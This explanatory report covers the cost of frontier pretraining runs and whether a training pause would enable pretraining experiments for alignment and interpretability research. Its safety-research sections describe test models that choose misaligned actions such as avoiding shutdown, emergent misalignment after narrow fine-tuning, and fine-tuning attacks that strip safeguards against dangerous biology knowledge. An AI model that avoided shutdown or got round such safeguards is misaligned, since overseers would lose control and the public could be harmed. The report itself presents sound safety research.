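# The economics of frontier pretraining runs, and how a pause in training would change alignment research

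## How frontier models are trained, and the argument about a pause

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the network. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. The biggest pretraining runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few organisations can afford them.

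Most research on the safety of these models starts from a finished model. But some questions are about what pretraining itself puts into a model, and researchers can answer those only by pretraining another model differently. During 2026, several groups proposed halting or slowing the training of the most capable models. It is unclear whether a pause would lead to more or less of this pretraining research, because the research needs the same chips and engineers that a pause would restrict or redirect.

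### The stages of training

Companies publish little about their largest training runs, so the best guide to the process is an unusually open project from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the project's six language models, the largest of which has about 375 billion parameters. The team released the models with their training data, code and logs.

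In pretraining, the network reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training software then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model repeated this over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, computer code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the project's pretraining data were synthetic, meaning other models wrote them. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language, and it uses most of the compute, or chip time.

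The next stage, which many developers call midtraining, is shorter and uses selected data. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the data are weighted towards what the finished model will need. In this stage, the largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work, while the length of text it could handle at once grew from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Midtraining can have a large effect for its length. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised one model's score on a software-engineering test from 60.7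 to 64.5, with identical fine-tuning afterwards.

Post-training turns the resulting model into something people can use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the outcomes, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The K2 Team trained five copies of their largest model this way, each for a different kind of work such as search or scientific reasoning, then merged them and fine-tuned the merged model to fix its remaining weaknesses.

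### Test runs and the final run

A final run is the training run that produces a model meant for use, and a frontier run is a final run about as large as the largest of its time. Developers prepare for frontier runs in advance. The K2 Team, for example, settled its main choices in small experiments beforehand because pretraining takes most of the compute.

One such choice was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The team trained small models of several sizes at many learning rates and found that the best rate fell roughly with the square root of the model's size, so a model four times as large needed half the rate. They then extrapolated this trend to 375 billion parameters. They chose the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment, in a similar way. In three small networks, halving the batch lowered the final training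 error by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. The improvement on text outside the training set was much smaller, and one of the three networks did slightly worse. The team halved the batch for the largest model on the basis of this rather mixed evidence.

Results from small runs can mislead if a developer assumes they will hold at full scale. The K2 Team chose its mix of training data by predicting how each mix would score at full scale, rather than picking the one that scored best in small trials, and this led them to use more web text. Their later runs give some support to this kind of extrapolation. Four models, the largest with nearly ten times the parameters of the smallest, followed almost the same curve of falling error once the team adjusted for each model's final error.

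A large run can still run into problems when its error curve has been forecast well. On the largest model, the team went back to an earlier saved copy 40 times, mostly after sudden jumps in the error. At one point the error rose from about 0.9 to about 18, and restarts from the nearest saved copy kept hitting the same jump until the engineers went back some 3,500 steps. A large run needs skilled people to watch it as well as chips, so any estimate of what an experiment of that size would displace should include both.

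All this preparation uses more of the budget than the final run does. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Research compute is all the compute a developer spends on making models, as opposed to serving customers. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were about 12 and 23 per cent. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but in all three, final runs took a minority of the spending. A developer could therefore pretrain a model to study an alignment question by giving up some of its other experiments rather than its next product. The number of experiments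 it would have to give up depends on the size of the run.

### Measuring a run

The usual unit of size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, the size that one group of alignment researchers used in the experiment described below, the sum is:

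6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the rule counts only those active parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23.6 billion parameters per token, so its pretraining took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some ninety times the figure above. Its sibling has only 32 billion parameters in total, but it uses all of them for every token and was trained on 22 trillion tokens. That took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as the larger model. This matters for policy because a legal limit on training would probably be set in FLOP rather than parameters.

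### Alignment research, interpretability research and the case for changing pretraining

Alignment researchers look for ways to make an AI system do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Much of their work is on failures such as deception or resistance to shutdown, and on the training methods that make these failures more or less likely.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out which parameters and internal signals produce a given answer and what they represent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, lists "how well we can look inside it" among the things that decide whether people lose control of a model.

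Both are part of safety research, which is meant to make models less likely to cause harm. Capability research makes models able to do more.

A researcher in either field can question a finished model, fine-tune it or record its internal signals, all of which costs far less than pretraining. But fine-tuning happens after the model has picked up habits from trillions of tokens, and earlier studies suggest that models tend to slide back towards those habits. Researchers also cannot tell from a finished model alone which part of its training data gave it a particular trait. To find out, they have to train a second model in the same way but without that data.

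Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with text about AI itself. They suspected that models pick up bad behaviour partly from the many accounts of AI systems behaving badly in their training data. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters whose training data differed only in how much text it contained about AI systems behaving badly or well. They tested each model on thousands of invented situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. A model whose data included about 1 per cent of extra synthetic documents, showing AI systems behaving well under pressure, chose it 9 per cent of the time. On separate questions that the synthetic documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent, so the second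 model had not simply memorised answers. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates still differed, at 34 and 9 per cent.

These are small models answering two-choice questions, which is quite different from a frontier system acting on its own over several days. The same experiments also weaken the case for training from scratch, because Tice and colleagues still got most of the benefit when they added the documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of the run. To study a question like this one, a researcher with access to someone else's pretrained model might need only a fraction of the compute.

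### The argument

The rest of the discussion needs one more term. A pretraining experiment is a model that someone pretrains, wholly or in part, to answer a research question and not to sell. The argument to be tested concludes that a pause in frontier training would lead to more pretraining experiments on alignment and interpretability. "Pause" is meant broadly here, for any rule or decision that halts or slows frontier training. The argument has five premises:

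1. Some alignment questions can be settled only by pretraining models differently, at or near frontier size.
2. Developers able to do this mostly do not, because in a race the opportunity cost is too high.
3. A pause would lower that cost.
4. The rules of the pause would permit the experiments.
5. Those who hold the compute would then choose to run them, and could still pay.

The argument needs all five premises, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third. If a premise failed, the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. For example, a government could order experiments that no company would choose to run.

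The argument depends heavily on the size condition in premise 1. Tice and colleagues learned something about pretraining with about 1 per cent of the FLOP that went into the largest K2-Horizon model. If results like theirs carry over to larger models, researchers can keep running small experiments whether or not anyone pauses, and the argument loses its force. The argument therefore requires questions whose answers change with scale, or that do not arise in small models.

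Premise 2 is about opportunity cost, which is what the same chips and staff would have produced in their best other use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats capability research, safety research and paying customers as drawing on one stock of chips, so chips used for safety research are unavailable to the other two. In a race, a developer also loses time. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a field in which the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic accepted the delay anyway, so the opportunity cost is not always too high. The premise would also fail if developers skip these experiments for reasons unrelated to the race, perhaps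 because they doubt the results would be useful or lack people to run them. It would also fail if developers already run the experiments and keep the results to themselves.

Premise 3 looks close to a truism, since chips barred from training the next frontier model must be worth less to their owner. How much less depends on what else the chips can be used for. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, lists earning revenue from customers and doing safety research as the two main uses for compute that a slowdown frees. If customers would buy every available hour, a pause can't lower the cost of an experiment below the revenue those hours would have earned. Gan cites a company filing in which Anthropic states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply.

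Premise 4 is at risk because a pretraining experiment is itself a training run, and the rules of a pause may not distinguish it from other training runs. Under the strictest option in the AI Futures Project's proposals, companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, which rules out both frontier training and pretraining experiments. Under a milder option, they would have to reserve a share, perhaps a quarter, for safety research and publish the results. The group prefers publication to inspection because it expects regulators to have great trouble separating safety work from capability work. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore in tension, because under a tighter ban on training, less progress is lost by running an experiment, but the ban is also less likely to allow it.

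Even with permission and spare chips, the owner would still have to choose to use them for research, as premise 5 assumes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), another proposal from the same group, shows how small the share for research could be. It gives the example of a company that cuts capability research from 64 per cent of its compute to 19. The share serving customers rises from 19 per cent to 51, while the share for all other research rises from 4 per cent to 11. Pretraining experiments would have to compete for that 11 per cent with every other kind of safety research, most of which needs much less compute per project. The company would also need money to run its chips and pay its researchers when investors could no longer count on a stronger model next year.

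## What a pretraining run costs

The share of a developer's research budget that a pretraining experiment would use depends on which cost one counts. The simplest is the rent for the chips during the run. A developer that owns its hardware would instead count the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity and salaries. A broader measure includes all the research compute used to develop the model. Opportunity cost matters most to a developer deciding whether to run an experiment at all. These figures can differ tenfold for the same model, so a claim that nobody can afford an experiment means little unless it specifies the cost.

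### Renting the chips

Denain and Wu turn the size of a run into dollars with one equation:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed a run achieves, and it is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the number of useful operations one chip does in an hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by that number gives the chip-hours to pay for.

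Denain and Wu base their estimates on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 35 per cent utilisation, one H800 does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 8 million chip-hours, which cost $16 million at $2 an hour.

The table below shows the same calculation for three sizes of run. The smallest is the size of one of the models that Tice and colleagues trained, and the largest is meant to represent a frontier run.

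| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-hours at 35% utilisation | Cost at 35% and $2 an hour | Cost at 35% and $1.50 | Cost at 15% and $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10²² | 18,500 | $37,000 | $28,000 | $129,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 8 million | $16 million | $12 million | $56 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 400 million | $800 million | $600 million | $2.8 billion |

The last two columns show the extremes of the ranges Denain and Wu assume for pretraining: 15 to 35 per cent for utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 for the price. Cost rises in proportion to the price and falls in proportion to utilisation, so the most expensive case costs nearly five times as much as the cheapest. Both extremes are unlikely, because each combines an unusual price with an unusual utilisation. The central column is still somewhat optimistic for an H800, since it assumes 35 per cent utilisation, the top of the range. Denain and Wu chose a low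 utilisation range because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips.

Training with 8-bit numbers raises the H800's peak speed to about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would cut the cost of the $16 million run to about $10.5 million if utilisation stayed the same. Each useful FLOP costs more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model spends much of that stage generating text, which uses chips less efficiently.

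The equation covers only the cost of the computation that leads to the finished model. The K2 Team also had to pay for the training steps it discarded each time it went back to an earlier saved copy. At the table's central rates, the final pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model would cost about $3.4 million, excluding any discarded steps.

### Owning the chips and paying the staff

Frontier developers seldom pay the public hourly price. Most own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud provider. To estimate what a run costs such a company, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charged each run for the value its hardware lost while the run was going on. They assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve on them, which leaves a chip worth about 72 per cent of its purchase price after a year. The charge is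 then roughly:

amortised cost ≈ value of each chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip loses value. A chip worth a hypothetical $30,000, including its share of the server and network, would cost about $1.10 an hour before electricity, a little over half the $2 rent used above. Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap. Their cost estimates were about twice as high on average when they used cloud rental prices.

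Cottier and colleagues applied the method to 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The cost of training such a model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs estimated from rental prices grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. The most expensive publicly announced runs were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. They extended the trend from GPT-4 and forecast that the most expensive announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

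Buying the hardware costs far more than using it for one run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the chips, servers and networking for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the run's amortised cost of $40 million. The lower figure therefore applies to a researcher only if somebody already owns a suitable cluster and will share it.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated, for four models, the cost of the experiments before the final run and of the people who did the work. With company shares counted as part of staff pay, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total, computing hardware for 47 to 64 per cent, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent. Without the shares, staff accounted for 19 to 33 per cent. The staff figures are rough because they rest on guesses about how much time each listed contributor spent on a model. Even the lowest of them suggest that chips left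 idle by a pause would supply only part of what a large experiment needs.

If chips improve as fast as Cottier and colleagues assume in their depreciation rate, a fixed amount of computation gets about 28 per cent cheaper each year. A run that costs $16 million today would cost about $6 million in three years, so alignment experiments of a fixed size are becoming more affordable. Experiments that have to match the frontier are rapidly becoming more expensive, because at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year the largest runs would cost about fourteen times as much in three years.

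### The research behind a final run

To cover experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of each final run by a factor of between 1.2 and 4. Denain and Wu's later figures point to a larger multiple, at least for a company as a whole:

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
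| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

On these figures, total research compute cost four to ten times as much as the final runs. The two sets of multiples are not directly comparable, because Cottier and colleagues estimated the work behind a single model, while Denain and Wu counted all of a company's spending on research compute.

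Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' spending from their Hong Kong listing documents. They matched it to models released about a quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development some months before release. They estimated the cost of the final runs, including post-training, with the equation above. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for price and utilisation.

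The percentages have several limitations. They are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably took a larger share of the computation. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, but that is too low because the total still includes video research. Z.ai disclosed only what it paid other companies for research compute and left out any hardware of its own.

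Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier spend less on exploration, since they can learn from the leaders which methods work. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, so the data from three companies don't settle the question.

The same reasoning applies to safety research. Suppose a developer has just trained a model and wants to train it again with one kind of text removed. The developer already knows a learning rate, batch size and data mix that work, so it can skip most of the exploration and pay for little more than the second run. It would save less if it were testing a new kind of network, such as one meant to be easier to interpret, because it would have to repeat many of the small tests that come before any large run. The final run might again account for less than half of the cost.

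### What the companies spend

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a planned sale of shares, gives a more recent account of compute spending. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the compute spending went to research and development, and puts the share that served customers at less than a third.

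Gan derives a tighter limit from the same accounts. Serving paying customers took at most 38 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 per cent or more in 2026 included compute for free users or the company's own staff, so the research share could be much lower. Gan also collects outside estimates for 2025, in which research and development made up about 60 per cent of compute spending at Anthropic and about half at OpenAI.

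OpenAI's accounts for 2025 became public through a journalist, and they are harder to break down. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports total costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on the forecast of billion-dollar runs. If final runs took the same share of its non-customer compute as they took of research compute at the three companies above, Anthropic spent $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion on final runs in half a year. That sum may cover several models, and the non-customer total overstates research compute. A single run could therefore plausibly cost several hundred million dollars, which is not far from the trend Cottier and colleagues projected.

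Anthropic's compute spending is also growing very quickly, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company has begun to publish how it divides its compute. From Anthropic's figures, Gan estimates that safety work used about 6 per cent of research compute in one week of 2026. If that share held through the third quarter, safety research had roughly $440 million of compute at most, a little over half the price of the largest run in the first table.

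Much of this money is already committed. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in the prospectus and reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 per cent of them by value. An experiment on chips that the company must pay for anyway adds little to its bills, so the main loss is the other work those chips would have done.

The chips used in a pretraining run could have done a great deal of other work, because Anthropic can move compute between uses fairly freely. In a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its chips as "a single, fungible pool". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software that makes this possible, which assigns work to several makes of chip across different cloud providers.

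The chips could instead serve customers, and the accounts allow a rough estimate of what that would earn. If paying customers used at most 27 per cent of a compute bill of $8.945 billion, Anthropic earned at least $6.70 in revenue for every dollar of compute spent serving them. At that rate, the chips for a $16 million experiment could have brought in over $100 million. This is an average, and the last hour of compute sold probably earns less. If it earned half as much, as Gan's model assumes for extra customer compute, running the experiment would still mean giving up more than $50 million in revenue, over three times its rental cost. These estimates apply only if customers would have bought the extra hours.

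### Opportunity cost as delay

A developer could instead take the chips from capability research, and then it pays in time. Suppose the pace of research varies as compute to the power *e*, where *e* lies between 0 and 1. Gan uses *e* = 1/2, which means that a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. If the developer gives up a share *s* of its research compute for a time *T*, its pace drops to (1 − *s*)^*e* of what it was. By the end of that time it has fallen behind by:

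delay = *T* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*e*)

If the developer gives up 10 per cent of its compute for 90 days and *e* = 1/2, its pace falls to √0.9, or about 94.9 per cent, of the usual rate. It loses 5.1 per cent of the 90 days, or about 4.6 days.

The delay is less than nine days because extra compute has diminishing returns in this model. A developer with slightly less compute can drop its least promising experiments and keep the rest. For the same reason, a slow experiment causes less delay than a fast one. Stopping all other research for nine days would use the same number of chip-hours as giving up 10 per cent of compute for 90 days, but it would delay the developer by the full nine days.

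The right value of *e* is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Setting *e* to 0.45 gives a delay of 4.2 days in the example above, compared with 2.8 days at 0.3 and 7.7 days at 0.85.

Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 shows what this means for runs of different sizes. If 73 per cent of it again went to uses other than paying customers, the company had about $7.3 billion of such compute for the quarter. Treating all of that as research compute, and spreading each run over 90 days at the central prices in the first table, gives these delays:

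| Size of run (FLOP) | Share of the quarter's compute | Delay with *e* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10²² | 0.0005% | 20 seconds |
| 10²⁵ | 0.2% | 2.4 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 11% | 5 days |

The true delays are longer, since research had only part of the $7.3 billion. At the highest price and lowest utilisation in the first table, the largest run would cause a delay of about 19 days. But the gap between the rows is so wide that these corrections hardly affect the comparison. The loss of compute needed for the race may explain why a leading developer avoids alignment experiments at frontier size, but not why it would refuse one of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would set it back by hours. For a company the size of Z.ai, though, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 30 per cent of a quarter's research compute and cause a delay of two weeks.

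These delays assume that the experiment uses only chips. If it also took 10 per cent of the research staff for 90 days, Greenblatt's exponents would give a delay of nine days, more than double the 4.2 days for compute alone. Experienced engineers may be scarcer than chips, in which case the second row of the table is too optimistic.

Growth in compute, by contrast, shortens the delay. A developer that falls behind now can make up the lost work in less time later, when it has more chips and each day of work achieves more. In one of Gan's examples, a developer needs 18 months at full speed to reach a certain level of capability, but halves its research compute throughout. It arrives 4.1 months late if compute doubles every six months, and 7.5 months late if compute doesn't grow. The same effect applies to a short diversion. If research capacity doubles in a year, a developer that loses 4.6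 days of work today would reach a milestone a year from now about 2.3 days late.

An experiment can also offset some of its cost by teaching the developer how to train better models. This side effect, called spillover, makes safety work cheaper for the developer but weakens the case that such work doesn't advance capabilities. The value of a lost day also depends on how close competitors are, since losing five days matters more to a company with a rival a week behind than to one with a six-month lead.

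The formula is least reliable for the largest experiments, because it treats compute as something a developer can give up in small amounts. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 186,000 closely linked H800 chips for 90 days. A developer may have only one cluster of that size and probably wants it for its next model. If the experiment has to finish before that model can be trained, the delay is 90 days instead of five.

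## Alignment and interpretability experiments that need their own pretraining

Most safety research needs no pretraining run of its own. An experiment can do without one if fine-tuning a finished model would answer the same question, in which case limits on large training runs hardly affect it.

Some experiments on emergent misalignment need their own pretraining runs, while others need only fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment occurs when someone fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, and the model then behaves badly on unrelated subjects too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why some questions bring out more of this behaviour than others. They fine-tuned finished models, most of them with 32 billion parameters, on data such as risky financial advice, and compared the results with the original pretrained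 models. On the two larger sets of test questions, the harmlessness scores before and after had an average correlation of about 0.3. Some of the variation may therefore come from pretraining, but fine-tuning alone could not show which pretraining text was responsible.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned finished models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that misalignment spread more strongly to prompts asking for the same kind of task, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same topic. To test whether misalignment spreads further in a model that has already seen misaligned examples in pretraining, they had to control the pretraining data, so they pretrained GPT-2-small, a 2019 design with about 124 million parameters, on an artificial language. A larger share of misaligned examples widened the spread for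 a hard task. However, "misaligned" in this language only means the second of two arbitrary answers, which is very different from a real model giving harmful advice.

Some experiments fall between the two, because a researcher can resume pretraining from a saved copy of a model instead of starting again.

### Changing the training data

The most direct pretraining experiment is to change the training data, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI systems. They trained four models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then another 50 billion tokens in midtraining. One used ordinary data, one had added examples of AI behaving well, and one had a similar amount of added text showing AI behaving badly. For the fourth, they removed most discussion of AI using a list of blocked terms, which flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data.

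The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Pretraining data | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The bad examples had a small effect, which did not carry over to new questions. After post-training, the model pretrained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training.

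The team also tested how late they could add the good examples. They trained their main model on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, spread over the whole run. They trained another version on only half a billion, added in an extra stretch of 1 billion tokens after midtraining. After post-training, the main model chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time and the late version 15.2 per cent, so adding a small amount of data late worked about as well as spreading roughly ten times as much over the whole run. Before post-training, the late examples had the larger effect.

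The extra training takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the six-times rule, which would cost under $100 at the central rates in the previous section, compared with $37,000 for a full run. The team had to pay for the full run to learn that the cheap version was nearly as good, but anyone who now wants to try different examples can start from an existing model.

In tests by Tice and colleagues, the good examples did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, although their benefit did survive further training on harmless data. A developer who relied on good pretraining data would therefore still have to watch what went into fine-tuning.

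The models with added good examples also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. The team could not tell how much of this drop was due to chance, because they could not afford to train each model several times.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied dangerous knowledge rather than behaviour. Developers can train a finished model to withhold such knowledge, but anyone who can download the model can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The paper tested whether a model that had never read the dangerous material would be harder to tamper with. Researchers can't test this by fine-tuning a finished model, because it has already read the material.

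*Deep Ignorance* pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Its strong filter dropped every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, about 8 per cent of pretraining documents. A gentler filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute for a run, even with the classifier applied throughout.

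They measured knowledge with a public set of biology questions that stand in for more dangerous ones. After they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model got 43 per cent right and the strongly filtered model got 35 per cent, where chance is 25 per cent. On a version that scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare them, the unfiltered model got 36 per cent and the filtered model 24 per cent, which is no better than chance. The filtered model's average score for general knowledge and reasoning was almost the same as the unfiltered model's, at 55.5 per cent compared with 56.1.

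The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly broke those safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. No defence O'Brien and colleagues tried held against that attack combined with fine-tuning. They also note that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker who could manage 100 could probably continue for much longer. They expect good data for the attack to be harder to find than compute.

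They suspect that filtering works best for precise facts, which only a small number of documents contain. A model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere in the data, and earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had mixed results. Later findings by Tice and colleagues fit this explanation, since removing discussion of AI did far less than adding good examples.

Several large developers have announced that they filter harmful material from their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Some of these experiments may therefore already happen in private, at full scale, which would weaken the argument's second premise, that developers mostly do not run them. But measuring a filter's effect also requires an unfiltered model trained in the same way, so a filtered product alone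 is not a complete experiment.

### Changing the network or the way it learns

Interpretability researchers pretrain for a different reason, which is to get models that are easier to understand. In an ordinary network, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which makes it hard to trace how the model reaches an answer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether having far fewer connections would help in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights, or connection strengths, and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

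The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without pushing the error above a set level. What remained is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

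The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another responds differently to single and double marks. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. Removing circuits like this one while leaving the rest of the network intact made the model much worse at the task.

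They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. In one model, the circuit that tracked nested lists averaged a signal over all the preceding text. The team reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. It did, and very long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of the circuit, because the prediction could have failed.

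The method takes a lot of compute and labor for what it produces. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and run only slightly faster when many of those numbers are zero. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect to train a frontier model this way. The tasks they explained in full were among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day.

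They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the central rates, one run would cost $50 million to $500 million. Better data and training methods would lower the figure, but this interpretability experiment could cost nearly as much as a frontier run while producing a model far behind the frontier.

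A cheaper option is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between their internal signals. Only the sparse model needs new pretraining. Gao and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the wrong quotation mark by changing a single signal in the sparse model and translating the change. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the sparse model to a narrow but important subject, such as deception.

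Once someone has trained a sparse model, other researchers can also reuse it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the sparse model OpenAI released and finds that a substantial fraction of its nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own. This was not true of the ordinary models used for comparison.

Changing how a network learns can also make dangerous knowledge removable. Normally, every document can adjust every parameter, so what the model learns about one subject is spread through the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to choose which parameters each document can change. Researchers can then direct what the model learns about a dangerous subject into one part of the network and delete that part after training.

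In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version by training a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, and articles labeled as biology could change only that part. For about a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the model learned to manage without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

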